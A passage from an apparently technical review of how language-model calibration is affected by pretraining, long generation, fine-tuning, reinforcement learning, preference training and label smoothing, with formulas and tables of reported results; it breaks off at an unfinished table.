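Good calibration on short answers does not extend to long passages, where the gap that Cao measured keeps growing. The property that fails there is called entropy calibration:

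$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}[-\ln \hat p\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\ln \hat p\,].$$

The left side is the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is. If the entropy is larger than the right side, the model writes more randomly than expected from its performance on human text, and the output becomes incoherent. If it is smaller, the output tends to be repetitive.

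The experiment used 19 base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems after a context that included 128 tokens of human writing. Each kind of text had 5,000 examples, with up to 1,024 tokens of output. The log loss per token rose as the models' own text went on, but stayed flat or fell slightly on human text.

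One extract from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with an entropy of 0.07, was a fluent encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*. Extracts with an entropy near 2.5 read like ordinary articles, and one at 7.6 was a jumble of letters, symbols and fragments of web code.

The drift arises because a model trains on human text but has to continue its own, so any odd token it produces becomes part of the context for the next one. An earlier result by Braverman and others (2020) limits how fast this can happen. If the model's distribution is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the true one, its entropy at step $t$ can differ from its log loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. Even a model that is very accurate on single tokens can therefore drift a long way. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.11 at the first token, 1.01 at the hundredth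 and 3.17 at the thousandth.

Cao offers a simplified explanation of why larger models do little better. Imagine a model that learns word frequencies from $m$ training tokens and goes off the rails whenever it produces a token it saw only once. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. For a large vocabulary and $\alpha$ above 1, the chance of producing such a rare token at any step is then proportional to

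$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 1, as it is for ordinary prose, the exponent is close to zero and more data barely improves calibration, because new rare words keep appearing. Program code has fewer rare words and a larger $\alpha$, so calibration on code should improve faster. Cao compared this prediction with how calibration error changed with model size.

| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Measured, Llama 2 and Pythia | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
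|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A model a hundred times larger still has about 55% of the error if the exponent is −0.13, and about 20% if it is −0.35. The predicted order is correct, but three kinds of text are too few to establish the relationship.

Developers can suppress the drift by sampling at a lower temperature or by excluding unlikely tokens. Both methods reduce variety, and in Cao's tests temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 lowered the entropy but raised the log loss on human text. Cao proves that this cost is avoidable in principle. The method changes the probability of each candidate token $y_t$ to something proportional to

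$$\exp\bigl[(1+\lambda_t)\ln \hat p(y_t) - \lambda_t H(y_t)\bigr],$$

where $H(y_t)$ is the expected entropy of everything the model would write after that token, and $\lambda_t$ is a weight fitted to the data. A positive weight steers the model away from tokens that tend to lead to chaos, even if they look harmless by themselves. If another model can predict $H$ accurately, this brings the entropy close to the log loss without raising the log loss. The procedure requires a separate predictor for each position and each token in the vocabulary, which makes it impractical.

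### How both findings can hold

Semantic calibration concerns only how often the top answer is right, while entropy calibration covers all of the model's uncertainty, including uncertainty about wording. A model can vary its phrasing too much and still answer "Paris" exactly as often as it should, because grouping the replies by meaning removes the excess variety before semantic calibration is measured.

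Entropy calibration is also an average over all prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a model might answer half of a set of yes-or-no questions with confidence 0.9 and be right 80% of the time, and answer the other half with confidence 0.8 and be right 96% of the time. Its entropy matches its log loss almost exactly, although its confidence is 10 points too high on the first half and 16 points too low on the second. A model can therefore have calibrated entropy without calibrated confidence, and the reverse is also possible.

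Answer length also matters, because a direct answer ends after a few tokens, before much drift can build up. Chain-of-thought answers are longer, and there the base models' samples were more scattered than they should have been, as drift would also make them. The drift and the scatter may be related, but neither study tested this, and Nakkiran and colleagues instead attribute the scatter to the model's inability to foresee its answer.

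### Why calibrated base models make false statements

The lower limit that Kalai and colleagues prove for errors on arbitrary facts comes from a more general result. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and they assume that the training data contain no errors. Then they turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The classifier faces a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. If $e$ is the share it misjudges, the model's rate of false output satisfies

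$$\text{error rate} \ge 2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, measures miscalibration. $A$ is the set of accepted texts, $\hat p(A)$ is the probability the model gives them, and $p(A)$ is their share of the training distribution.

The bound follows from adding the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Each error it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the share of errors it accepts is at most the probability that the model produces an accepted error. The share of valid texts it rejects is $1 - p(A)$, which is at most $1 - \hat p(A) + \delta$. Here $1 - \hat p(A)$ is the probability that the model produces a rejected text, which is either an error or valid. The rejected valid texts contribute at most $|V|/|E|$, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The two shares sum to $2e$, so $2e$ is at most the model's error rate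 plus $|V|/|E|$ plus $\delta$.

No classifier can tell a true birthday from a false one for people missing from the training data, so $e$ is close to one half. There are also 364 wrong dates for each right one. A calibrated model that states birthdays for these people is therefore nearly always wrong.

To estimate how often such people come up, Kalai and colleagues adapt a method of Alan Turing's. If a sample of ten names contains three that appear exactly once, the chance that the next name will be new is about three in ten. They call the corresponding share of facts in the training data the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. For $N$ training examples about patternless facts, where the prompt fixes the format and each question has at least $|E_c|$ possible wrong answers, the model's error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%,

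$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

Suppose that 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, and that $\delta$ is zero.

| Training examples | Last correction for sample size | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | no limit |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

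The familiar statement that a 20% singleton rate implies an error rate of at least 20% is thus a large-sample approximation. This lower bound cannot be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the case with 100 million examples.

### Objections to the bound

Language models can abstain when they are uncertain, so the theorem does not make false statements inevitable for every model, as Kalai and colleagues explain in a post on OpenAI's website. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Its $\delta$, which in this case equals the share of training questions that have a real answer, is large enough that the bound allows an error rate of zero. Such a model fits the training text badly, so pretraining would not produce it. Later training could in principle teach a model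 to abstain more often, though many tests reward guessing.

Another objection is that the assumptions don't match real training text, which contains errors and in which most facts can be stated in several ways. Kalai and colleagues expect both complications to raise the error rate, so the lower limit should still hold. The assumption that facts have no pattern is more restrictive. A person's name may hint at a nationality or a decade of birth, and a model can use such hints to guess better than chance. The singleton formula doesn't apply to these facts.

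The bound of Kalai and colleagues is also "entirely theoretical", in the words of co-author Santosh Vempala. Measuring the singleton rate of a real training set would mean identifying every statement of every fact in it, in every wording. Miao and Kearns (2025) later studied singleton rates, calibration and false statements empirically.

The theorem also counts all false statements equally, although a calibrated model's wrong guesses at unknown birthdays are low-confidence errors. If a researcher samples 50 such guesses, the most common date will usually appear only twice, which gives a semantic confidence of 4%. A simple confidence threshold would catch the error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a deployed model, for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

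A base model can repeat a common misconception in every sample, which makes the error harder to detect. The theory of semantic calibration does not cover this case, because the answer key does not follow the distribution of the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect that base models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions.

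## Fine-tuning with cross-entropy, preferences and rewards

Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant by instruction tuning, which usually means supervised fine-tuning on example conversations followed by reinforcement learning. This tends to improve accuracy but worsen calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six tuned open models with their base versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Each tuned model answered twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its own chat template, the formatting that marks text as the user's or the assistant's.

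| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base and tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8%, 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0%, 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7%, 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4%, 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5%, 58.1% |
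| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0%, 74.5% |

Tuning raised the ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat template added another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase. The increase from tuning ranged from 0.022 for the larger Llama to 0.322 for the smaller Gemma. Each developer used a different recipe with several stages, so these figures cannot show which stage caused the increase.

Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even before tuning. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage for each of the four options separately, the base models had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52, and the tuned models with the template had an ECE between 0.41 and 0.71. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that answers "90%" every time scores very badly.

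### Own-answer bias

The template also affects how a tuned model rates an answer it is given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in a candidate answer to a question. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. On MMLU they tried all four options in both places, so the answer attributed to the model was often one it would not have chosen.

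| Method | Extra confidence in "own" answers, six open models | Extra ECE, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 | 0.076 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.112 |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 | 0.222 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message, depending on the method, and 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn. The bias also appeared on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options.

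Tuned models often agree too readily with users, which would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model normally writes answers it finds probable, so an answer's presence in the assistant's turn is evidence for it. They did not test this explanation. The percentage version also changed the question from "your answer" to "the answer", which may explain part of the gap.

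A user can use the effect by copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking for a confidence rating. This lowers the ECE without retraining, but the totals above 100% show that much of the overconfidence remains.

### When SFT improves calibration

SFT uses the same proper loss as pretraining, so SFT on multiple-choice questions should improve calibration if the model does not overfit.

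*Know When You're Wrong* tested this on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B, whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning. It trained three copies of the model on the same 35,000 examples from seven question sets. The first used SFT. The second used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The third used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label or, for written answers, the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer.

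| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE compared with the starting model, and only DPO lowered the AUROC, although the paper describes both methods as degrading the reliability of confidence.

The conditions favoured SFT. The test questions came from the same seven sets as the training data. The training data also included the model's own answers to mathematics and trivia questions, labelled right or wrong, so SFT applied a proper score directly to the confidence measure used in the test.

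A smaller experiment suggests that the benefit can carry over to new questions. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples per task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the models started with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.30. SFT reduced it to between 0.06 and 0.09, while GRPO left it between 0.15 and 0.24. On OpenBookQA, which was not used in training, every SFT model had an ECE below 0.05. The GRPO models were about three points more accurate on average, but they wrote out their reasoning first while the SFT models answered immediately, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the answer format.

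### Evidence that seems to contradict this

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that SFT made confidence scores worse about as often as better. It covers six models, three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and mathematics) and twelve ways of computing confidence. Of the 216 combinations, 112 got worse and 104 improved, as measured by the prediction-rejection ratio. Like AUROC, this ratio depends only on how well confidence ranks good answers above bad ones.

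The even split is partly an artefact. Several of the twelve scores, such as entropy, go up when a model is less certain, and the analysis appears not to have reversed their sign, so the same change can count as an improvement on one score and a decline on another. For BART on reading comprehension, the ratio rose by 0.626 with average token probability and fell by 0.638 with average token entropy. In mathematics the two changes were −0.467 and +0.467. With token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. Some of the improvement occurred because the models were not properly attempting the task before SFT.

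The same paper finds that token probabilities rise with repeated passes over the training data. In all 18 combinations, more than half of the answers gained confidence from one pass to the next. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality stayed the same or fell in 45% of the changes, and both rose in only 8%. Between the first pass and the end of training, this model's confidence rose while its quality fell on 51% of the questions. This was an extreme case. In 16 of the 18 combinations, confidence and quality moved in the same direction on most questions.

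Confidence can rise while the ranking stays stable, because the prediction-rejection ratio does not change when every confidence goes up by the same amount. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they appear to in their summaries.

### What decides the effect of SFT

The number of passes over the training data probably affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* trained for about one and a half passes, too few for much memorisation, while the epoch-by-epoch analysis in *Confident in a Confidence Score* ran for ten. No experiment here varied the number of passes and measured ECE, so this is an inference from the general theory of overfitting.

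A small dataset does not by itself ruin calibration, since Yaldiz and colleagues improved it with 500 examples. When *Confident in a Confidence Score* varied the number of examples from 100 to 2,000, the ranking changed significantly in 31 of the 216 combinations. Larger sets also meant more training steps, and when the paper held the number of steps constant, only 13 significant differences remained.

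The source of the training answers has a large effect on accuracy. When *Know When You're Wrong* trained a model on the original solutions to the GSM8K mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. With correct solutions that the model had written itself, it rose to 94.6%. But training on self-generated text does not always help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhu and others that named synthetic data as a main cause of miscalibration. The experiment on Qwen3 trained the model to imitate only correct solutions and added separate labels for right and wrong, but ordinary synthetic conversations may lack both safeguards.

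Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model is another possible cause. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced false answers and later increased them. This fits the idea that repeated training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer without any basis. However, the finding concerns the number of false answers, not the model's confidence in them.

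The training target may explain more than any of these factors. A multiple-choice label records which answer is right, so cross-entropy on the label rewards a calibrated probability for each answer. An example conversation instead records what a knowledgeable writer wrote. If such writers state facts without hedging because they know them, the most probable imitation also lacks hedging, even on subjects the model's training covered poorly. The model can then fit its training text well and still sound too certain.

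### A reward with no price for overconfidence

Reinforcement learning gives up the proper loss altogether. Suppose there are two possible answers to some type of question, and the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. The model has no way to tell the cases apart and gives the first answer with probability $p$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

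| Probability of the first answer | Expected reward | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 0.60 | infinite |

The log loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, but the expected reward keeps growing until the model always gives the first answer. The expected reward equals one minus the expected absolute error of $p$, and absolute error is the improper loss from the rain example.

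If $z$ is the first answer's logit lead, the slope of the reward is $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which is positive at every finite $z$, so the reward pushes the logits apart without limit. Cross-entropy does this only when a model can fit all its training labels, whereas the 0/1 reward does it even when the favoured answer is wrong 40% of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a general version, which they call mode collapse. For a single question, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, so a model that always gives the same correct response is optimal, with the maximum reward of 1. They overstate the result when they conclude that every optimal model has this form. If a question has several correct responses, any mixture of them earns the same reward, so the model can keep its variety of wordings, though its semantic confidence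 is still 1.

Many training set-ups add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and starting models. In the example, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting odds of the first answer by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a starting probability of 0.6, the optimal probability is about 0.80. But *Know When You're Wrong* used a coefficient of 0.001, which makes the multiplier $e^{200}$, so the penalty does almost nothing to stop the probability from approaching 1. Yaldiz and colleagues removed the penalty altogether, as has become common.

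The trivia results in *Know When You're Wrong* show the predicted pattern. After answering, the model judged whether its answer was correct, and GRPO training used a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy under that reward is to say "Yes" with certainty when an answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" with certainty otherwise. The table sorts the answers into ten equal groups by confidence and gives accuracy and mean confidence for the middle groups.

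| Group | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.9%, 0.234 | 15.2%, 0.228 | 16.7%, 0.000 |
| 4 | 34.3%, 0.977 | 23.3%, 0.312 | 30.2%, 0.000 |
| 5 | 45.4%, 1.000 | 44.0%, 0.457 | 44.4%, 0.011 |
| 6 | 59.5%, 1.000 | 63.8%, 0.644 | 66.6%, 0.959 |
| 7 | 73.8%, 1.000 | 81.3%, 0.784 | 79.5%, 1.000 |

After GRPO, confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passes 50%. After SFT on the same labels, confidence rises gradually with accuracy. The starting model's confidence also jumped, but at about 30% accuracy. Moving the jump to 50% lowered the ECE on trivia from 0.255 to 0.191. The paper attributes GRPO's lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that cannot be the reason on trivia, where accuracy barely changed.

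Calibration error can fall even as a model grows more confident, if its accuracy also rises. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy over five sets of problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues nevertheless report that overconfidence increased, on a measure that adds up only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their own formula this measure can never be larger than the ECE, but they report 0.362 after training, so they must have calculated it some other way.

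### Confidence after written reasoning

Token probability may be the wrong measure of confidence for a model that reasons before it answers. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the three Qwen3 models before any further training. For every model and task, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94.6% of the responses. GRPO cannot reward well-calibrated answer-token probabilities if the model almost never produces them.

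They then replaced the reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token evidently copies the conclusion of the text before it, and its probability measures how clearly that text points to an answer. Any uncertainty would have to appear earlier, for example when separate attempts reach different conclusions, which can be detected by checking whether samples agree.

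Their remedy adds a cross-entropy loss on the final token. If the answer is right, the target is full probability on that answer, and if it is wrong, the target is an equal share for every option. On CommonsenseQA this lowered the ECE from between 0.15 and 0.24 under GRPO to between 0.11 and 0.16. The loss has a built-in bias, however. For an answer that is right with probability $q$ among $K$ options, the average target is

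$$q + \frac{1-q}{K},$$

and cross-entropy is lowest when the confidence equals this average. With two options and a 90% chance of being right, the best confidence under this loss is 0.95. Even perfect training would leave the model five points overconfident.

### Preferences and confident wording

Many chat assistants learn from comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers. DPO does this without a separate reward. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, its loss is

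$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p$ the model's probability and $p_0$ the starting model's. This is a cross-entropy, and therefore a proper score, but the event it scores is which answer a person prefers.

Training on a 60% preference for one answer can push that answer's probability close to 1. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability and people prefer the first in 60% of comparisons. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals 0.6, which requires the log-odds of the first answer to rise by $\ln(1.5)/\beta$. *Know When You're Wrong* used $\beta = 0.05$, which gives a rise of 8.1 and a final probability of 0.9997. With $\beta = 1$, the final probability would be 0.6. If people always prefer the first answer, the loss keeps falling as the log-odds rise, so no finite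 rise minimizes it.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral 7B model, a version with SFT, and the SFT version after further training with DPO. When the models answered in full sentences and confidence was measured by agreement among 50 samples, the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This agrees with their theory, which predicts calibration only after training with a proper loss and makes no prediction about other kinds of training. The comparison covers only one model family, and because the DPO model had also had SFT, it cannot show how training on preferences would affect a base model directly.

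Their wider set of instruction-tuned models was typically overconfident. The exception was when these models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics, where they were underconfident, as the base models were. They were still overconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on harder competition problems.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict people's preferences, and the language model is then trained to score highly on it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others (2025), who found that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. If two answers have the same content and the more confident one scores higher, training will make the confident wording more common. This can inflate the model's stated confidence even when its choice of answer doesn't change.

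Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO both reduce some kinds of false answers, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A tuned model can therefore make fewer errors than its base version and still be more overconfident.

### Tests that reward guessing

The 0/1 reward resembles the grading of most language-model tests, which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365 instead of zero.

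Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist after pretraining because most tests reward guessing. They imagine two models with the same knowledge. One indicates when it is uncertain and never makes up an answer, while the other always guesses when uncertain. The model that guesses scores higher on most tests, so developers who select models by those scores will prefer it. They think adding a few tests for false answers would not change this incentive, so they want to change how the main tests are scored.

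A penalty for wrong answers would discourage low-confidence guesses. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $k$ points, a guess with chance $q$ of being right has an expected score of $q - k(1-q)$, which is positive only if $q$ exceeds $k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 3 points, $q$ must exceed 75%.

The argument applies most directly where the test's scoring rule is also the training reward, as in the GRPO experiments. For other tests, it depends on how developers respond to published scores. It also explains guessing better than it explains confidence. A model could guess a birthday and add that it is 0.3% sure, and a 0/1 grader would give it the same score as for the guess alone, so the grading neither rewards nor penalises stated confidence. It does favour putting all the probability on the best guess, which inflates both token probability and agreement among samples.

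### Rewards with a Brier term

If the reward ignores stated confidence, one remedy is to include it. Damani and others proposed RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in which the model gives an answer and then a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the reward as

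$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score. For an answer with chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$q^2 - (c-q)^2.$$

For a given answer, the reward is highest when $c = q$, where it equals $q^2$, so the answer most likely to be right gets the highest reward. In the example with two answers, the first gets 0.36 with a confidence of 0.6, and the second gets 0.16 with a confidence of 0.4. The reward therefore favors both choosing the answer more likely to be right and stating its chance of being right.

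The log loss would not work as well here. If the reward were $Y$ minus the log loss of $c$, the first answer's expected reward would be at best $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. The Brier term avoids this problem because the best expected reward is $q^2$, which is never negative.

RLCR calibrates only the confidence the model states. The model still gets the highest expected reward by giving the first answer every time, so its semantic confidence goes to 1 while it correctly states 0.6. Agreement among samples would show the model to be as overconfident as before.

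### The dispute over accuracy

Some experiments with such rewards have found that accuracy falls. In tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR got 32.8% right on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 40.0% for GRPO with stated confidence, a gap of about two of the competition's 30 problems. Across all five sets of problems, RLCR averaged 56.5% and GRPO with stated confidence 57.4%, while ECE fell from 0.372 with GRPO to 0.139 with RLCR. GRPO without stated confidence averaged 60.4%, so most of the difference between it and RLCR came from asking the model to state its confidence.

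Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training would change the weights. They prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the right answers more common, which raises average confidence, while training for calibration has to lower it.

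Their calculation of the calibration gradient treats accuracy as fixed. Suppose half of the model's attempts at a question are right, with a confidence of 0.9 on the right ones and 0.8 on the wrong ones. Average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 above accuracy. If training raises the share of right answers to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.86. The gap grows to 0.36 when measured against the old accuracy but shrinks to 0.26 when measured against the new one. If the confidence of each answer stays the same and lies between 0 and 1, making right answers more common can never raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. The proof therefore establishes a conflict only when the accuracy target is fixed, and doesn't show that all joint training must face one.

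Other results also suggest that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. Wang and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 8B model with plain 0/1 rewards and with RLCR. On eight mathematics sets, RLCR had 65.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.145, compared with 64.2% and 0.315 for the plain reward. On eight sets of other questions, RLCR had 44.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.312, compared with 43.9% and 0.515 for the plain reward. The training software and settings differed from those of Ma and colleagues, and these differences may matter more than the conflict.

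Ma and colleagues' solution, DCPO, rewards the answer tokens and the confidence tokens separately. In their tests it reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. When they merged the rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Wang and colleagues found no such advantage for DCPO over RLCR. In their mathematics tests, DCPO was slightly less accurate (64.7%) with a somewhat lower ECE (0.122), and on other questions its ECE was slightly higher.

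DCPO's confidence reward is also not a proper score. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that combines the success rate over several attempts with the correctness of the current attempt. If the two parts have equal weight and the success rate is 60%, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. Expected absolute error is lowest at the more common target, so a model that has no information beyond the success rate does best by stating 0.8 rather than 0.6.

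### Confidence values that training never tries

A proper reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model actually produces. Wang and colleagues sampled stated confidences from three reasoning models before any such training and found fewer than 5% of them below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. For a value $c_i$ that the model states with probability $\pi_i$, the slope of the expected reward with respect to its logit is

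$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $\bar u$ the average over all values. If a model says "50%" once in a thousand answers, the factor $\pi_i$ makes the slope tiny, however well that value would have scored.

This limits what RLCR can learn. During Wang and colleagues' training run, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly moved probability among a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

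They therefore add a stage of SFT, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own correctness. If the success rate is 40%, a correct response gets 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The targets for each question average to its success rate, so stating the true probability still gives the best expected proper score. CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of responses for every target value, so that the model trains on low confidence as well as high. It trains the model to state the target confidence for every response, but to imitate the reasoning only of the correct ones.

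| Training of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Both stages use proper scores, and they complement each other. CalibSFT alone halved the ECE, but outside mathematics it made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. Reinforcement learning with the Brier term reversed that loss. CalibSFT also lowered the ECE of four other methods that reward calibration, both on mathematics and on other questions. Even the best combination in the table has an average calibration error of 18 points on questions unlike those it was trained on.

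## Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training targets rather than the loss. Christian Szegedy and others introduced it in 2016 to make an image classifier more accurate. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that it can also make a network better calibrated.

### The smoothed target

Ordinary cross-entropy training uses a target of 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label. Label smoothing moves a small share $\alpha$ of the probability to all $K$ labels equally, so the target for label $k$ becomes

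$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $y_k$ is the original target. With four labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct label gets 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions equal the targets, so the best prediction for a label that is always correct is 0.925. Its logit then leads each of the others by $\ln(0.925/0.025) = \ln 37$, or about 3.6. Without smoothing, a larger lead would always lower the loss.

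If label $k$ is correct with probability $q_k$, its average target is

$$(1-\alpha)\,q_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

and this is the prediction with the lowest expected loss. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* extends the result to smoothed versions of every strictly proper score. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best predictions are:

| True probability of the likeliest label | Two labels | Four labels |
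|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 0.6 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| 0.8 | 0.770 | 0.745 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.925 |

The true distribution therefore no longer minimises the loss, unless all labels are equally likely. More data would not fix this, because the average of the smoothed targets estimates the smoothed distribution (*Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, 2023). A model that fits these targets perfectly is underconfident by $\alpha(q - 1/K)$, where $q$ is the true probability of its answer.

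### One bias against another

Smoothing can improve calibration only if the model would otherwise be overconfident. Suppose a network has memorised the labels of a ten-class training set and is just as confident on new examples. Its confidence approaches 1 without smoothing and 0.91 with smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Accuracy on new examples | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
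| 98% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The same amount of smoothing makes the most accurate network underconfident and leaves the least accurate one very overconfident. Real networks are usually less confident on new examples than on memorised ones, so limiting the logits can lower their confidence on new examples by more than $\alpha$.

Müller and colleagues compared smoothing with temperature scaling on two image classifiers and on a translation model that predicts the next token.

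| Model and data | ECE, ordinary training | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
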